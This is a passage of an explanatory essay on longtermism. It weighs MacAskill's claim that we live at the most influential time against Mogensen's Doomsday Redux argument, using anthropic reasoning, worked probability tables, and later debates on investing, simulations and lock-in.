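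A low prior alone isn't enough to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds our apparent influence suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning could so easily explain it. Present events seem more important to us than past or future ones. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more done about extinction, including MacAskill by his own account, also have a motive to overstate the danger.

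MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, roughly estimates that people who don't live at the most influential time might still have a 1% chance of seeing strong apparent evidence that they do. That would be reasonable if one century in the past 10,000 years had given people such evidence, and he thinks more than one did, given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. At 1%, seeing such evidence can multiply the odds that we live at the most influential time by no more than 100.

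### Doubting both at once

Neither philosopher combines the two doubts, but Mogensen's figures and MacAskill's 1% are enough for a worked example. Start with 5% credence in the short future and 95% in the long one, with 10 billion important people in each. Assume that important people always seem important and that everyone else has a 1% chance of seeming so. The probability of seeming important in each way is then:

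- Short future, real importance: 5% × 10% = 0.5%
- Short future, illusory importance: 5% × 90% × 1% = 0.045%
- Long future, real importance: 95% × 0.01% = 0.0095%
- Long future, illusory importance: 95% × 99.99% × 1% = 0.95%

These add up to about 1.5%. Dividing each by the total gives a 36% chance of near-term extinction, a 63% chance of a long future in which our importance is an illusion, and a 0.6% chance of a long future in which it is real. The table shows the results for different chances of an illusion.

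| Chance of seeming important when one is not | Near-term extinction | Long future, illusory importance | Long future, real importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 36% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |

Mogensen's conclusion follows if illusions of importance are rare, and MacAskill's follows if they are common. Credence in the future longtermists hope for, a long one that we really can shape, always stays below 2%. A stricter standard of importance also favours MacAskill. If only a million people count as important and everyone else still has a 1% chance of seeming to be one of them, illusion almost entirely explains why we seem important, and credence in extinction stays at 5%.

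All of this assumes that the important people in a long history are spread evenly through it. If they all come early, then on the 1% figure the probability of extinction stays at 5% and the probability of the hoped-for combination rises to 87%.

### Mogensen's reply

In his 2022 reply, Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis implies that humanity will survive. If we knew this version was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. For Parfit, by contrast, the hinge of history is a time when our survival is in doubt.

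Mogensen suggests saying instead that the expected number of future people is astronomical. This changes the prior. Let N be the number of people from now on, in millions. If we knew N, SSA would give us a 1/N chance of being among the million most influential. Since we don't, we have to average over its possible values:

Pr(top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The expected value of 1/N can be very different from 1/E(N), one over the expected population, so the second can't be substituted for the first. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. For a future of a trillion trillion people, MacAskill's prior is 1 in a million trillion, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude smaller.

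But nearly all of Mogensen's larger figure comes from the possibility that we die out. If the other 90% of our credence goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, that future contributes less than one ten-trillionth of the figure. Anyone who starts with this prior and then learns that they are among the million most influential people should conclude that humanity is about to end. This is Doomsday Redux again, so the reply makes our influence credible only by making the long future that gave it importance very unlikely.

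MacAskill had already addressed part of this. In a note added to his post in March 2020, he accepted that the prior depends on how long civilisation lasts, and said he was interested in the joint claim that our time is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who believe in a time of perils need that joint claim to have a reasonable chance of being true, because they think it will probably turn out to be true if we act wisely. MacAskill argues that Parfit would have had to give the joint claim a probability of more than 10%, unless he thought our destruction extremely likely.

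SIA complicates the arithmetic because Mogensen's reply uses SSA alone. Suppose N is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The average of 1/N is 0.3. SIA makes the larger population five times as likely as the smaller, which lowers the average to 1/6, or 1 divided by the original expected population of 6. As a supporter of SIA, MacAskill could defend the simple formula, but only until he takes account of his location. Doing so cancels the effect of SIA and, if influential people are scattered evenly, returns the average to 0.3.

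### Does influence come early?

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) defends the time of perils view, rejected the even scatter in a comment on MacAskill's post. Extinction can happen only once, as can a lock-in, an event that fixes a civilisation's values or institutions indefinitely. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the probability of a decisive event should decline as we look further ahead.

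Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at first. If n periods pass without the event, its probability in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if nothing decisive has happened yet, the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. A variant that Ord prefers, which gives more weight to chances near zero or one, gives 1 in 4,000. He would also rather count lives than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to 5% and 2.5%, and he thinks ordinary evidence could easily raise them above 10%.

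MacAskill answered that Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, which is different from the chance that we are the most influential people. The rule gives wrong answers when applied to superlatives. It would make the first person who ever lived 50% confident of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. In a world of three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, which is three quarters rather than one. The results also depend heavily on whether we start counting at the origin of our species or at the industrial revolution.

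MacAskill adds in his chapter that the rule implies that the most influential people lived in the past. Ord had conceded something similar, since the simplest version of the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. He also said he wouldn't use the rule for strength when the total population is known. But he still defended the weaker claim that the prior should decline, and he thought MacAskill's prior proved too much, because it makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible simply by assuming that we will last a long time.

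Ord is right about the weaker claim, and MacAskill largely grants it. MacAskill's chapter gives two reasons to think influence comes early. While civilisation is confined to one planet, any given amount of resources is an unusually large share of the total. Growth is also unusually fast and can't continue for long, because even at 2% a year, the economy after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. This makes our apparent influence less suspicious, and so weakens Mogensen's argument. MacAskill can still say that nothing sets our own lifetimes apart from the rest of the next few millennia, and that comparison is what matters in deciding when to spend.

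### Spending now or saving

MacAskill concludes that longtermists should generally invest their resources. At a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Later altruists may also choose better. If you have a 60% chance of finding the right use for your money and a successor has an 80% chance, passing the money on is worth giving up as much as a fifth of the good the right use would do.

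MacAskill supports this with an inductive argument that influentialness has risen with knowledge since 1600, so we should expect it to keep rising. Mogensen replies that MacAskill never draws a clear line between direct spending and investment. The decision also depends on the gap between their returns, and if both returns have risen equally, the trend is no reason to wait.

The risk of extinction doesn't settle whether to spend money now or save it for 200 years. Savings are useless if nobody is left to spend them, but even with a 98% chance that humanity dies out in that time, the expected sum is more than 300 times the original. The better argument for spending now is that it might prevent an extinction in the next century, before the savings become available.

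Investing does not offer a way around Doomsday Redux either. Influentialness excludes investment, but Mogensen's importance covers every act open to a person, including setting up a fund for the year 2226. If such a fund could greatly improve the far future, its founder is very important. But this kind of importance comes largely from being early, since early savers have longer to collect returns. It therefore adds little evidence for extinction once we have accounted for our place in history.

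### Is extinction risk still the priority?

Accepting Mogensen's conclusion would not by itself make precautions pointless. Suppose a plan would cut the ordinary estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1%, raising the chance of survival by four percentage points. After adjusting for our importance, the same plan raises the chance of survival from about 2% to 9%, a gain of about seven points. A smaller plan that cuts the ordinary estimate from 5% to 4% raises the adjusted chance of survival by only half a point, rather than one.

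If we accept MacAskill's conclusion instead, our efforts probably matter much less than they seem to, but they may still be worthwhile because so much is at stake. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even 0.1% credence that we live at the hinge of history might justify substantial work on extinction risk. Ord made a related point after another commenter objected that, on Ord's prior, we are likely to have great influence only if the future is short. On a prior like Gott's, there is a 1 in k chance that the total number of people will be at least k times the number born so far. Each tenfold larger future is ten times less likely but contains ten times as many people, so it adds as much to the expected population as the one before. The expected population is therefore infinite, even though a vast future is very unlikely.

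Ord admits that this may be brittle. Assuming 100 billion births so far, if we were certain that there could never be more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, the expected total would be only about 20 trillion. That is still 200 times the number born so far, but far fewer than longtermists usually have in mind.

Thorstad questions whether the stakes are so high. He assumes a risk of 20% a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100. If that risk never falls, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future, just as it does at 15%. The gain is much larger if humanity is in a short time of perils. If the risk drops to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, removing this century's risk adds about 160,000 centuries. If it drops after fifty, the gain is about five. Harris describes a related paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, as a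 challenge to the view that slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe matters far more than tackling poverty or improving global health.

Mogensen now agrees that the case for longtermism arguably depends to a considerable extent on a time of perils. He said so in March 2025 in an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), and credited the point to "David", evidently Thorstad. To put extinction risk first, longtermists need to believe in a short period of danger whose outcome they can affect, but Doomsday Redux starts from those same beliefs. If they escape the argument by deciding that they are powerless, they lose their reason to act.

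### The simulation explanation

MacAskill's 2019 post also considers the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Our descendants would presumably study the most influential period more than any other, so they would simulate it more often. People who seem to live in that period would therefore be especially likely to be simulated. If we are simulated, preventing extinction would matter less, partly because the simulators could run another simulation. MacAskill preferred the more mundane explanation that some of the arguments for our influence are weak, and he leaves simulations out of his chapter's case against the hypothesis.

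Carl Shulman, another commenter, replied that simulations needn't reduce what is at stake. In his example, people at the decisive time can influence 10⁶⁰ future people and have 10⁵⁰ simulated copies, while people at an ordinary time can influence 10⁵⁵ and have 10⁴² copies. The decisive time still has far more influence overall. MacAskill answered that an individual should also consider how likely they are to be a copy. Dividing Shulman's figures for influence by the number of copies gives 10¹⁰ people for the decisive time and 10¹³ for the ordinary one, so an individual has more expected influence at the ordinary time.

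Shulman's calculation is right if you are in effect choosing for everyone who reasons exactly as you do, because the original person is among them. As noted in a further comment, SIA leads to the same advice, because it favours the hypothesis with more copies by just enough to offset the lower chance of being the original. Since MacAskill accepts SIA, the simulation explanation gives him little reason to change what he does.

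### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had come to trust detailed reasoning about particular technologies more than the assumption that our time is ordinary. He had informally compared the two for several years and found that detailed reasoning gave better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

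A good record on such forecasts is modest evidence that people can judge their importance over millions of years. But if it persuades us that illusions of importance are rarer than we thought, it also makes near-term extinction more probable. In the worked example, cutting the chance of an illusion from 1% to 0.1% raises the probability of near-term extinction from 36% to 83%, while the probability that we are really important in a long future rises only from 0.6% to 1.6%. MacAskill can avoid that result only if influential people come early in a long history. His point about investment in AI helps, because a change that is happening now and can happen only once is a reason to expect unusual influence near the beginning.

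MacAskill's main concerns now include lock-in as well as extinction. In the Tremlett discussion, he called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He mentioned institutions that advanced AI could enforce indefinitely and star systems that their first owners could defend against anyone. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought much about it. He worried that the effects of trying to improve values or institutions would fade over time unless a lock-in preserved them, whereas extinction is permanent.

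In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that longtermists should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become permanent this century. In their example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the rest of the future 5% worse. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would choose the government, although it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

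More recent work on whether to act now or wait considers much shorter periods. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the group where MacAskill works, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time for money and understanding to grow, while earlier ones may offer more neglected ways to reduce the risk of AI takeover. The note suggests that researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for 2027, and funders by preparing for 2035.

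Shifting attention from extinction to lock-in does not remove Mogensen's problem. He defines importance as making a large difference, of any kind, to the value of history, so people who could shape a permanent world order would be as important as people who could prevent extinction. Finding ourselves among them would still be evidence that history will be short if such people could appear at any point in a long history, but not if a lock-in has to come early.
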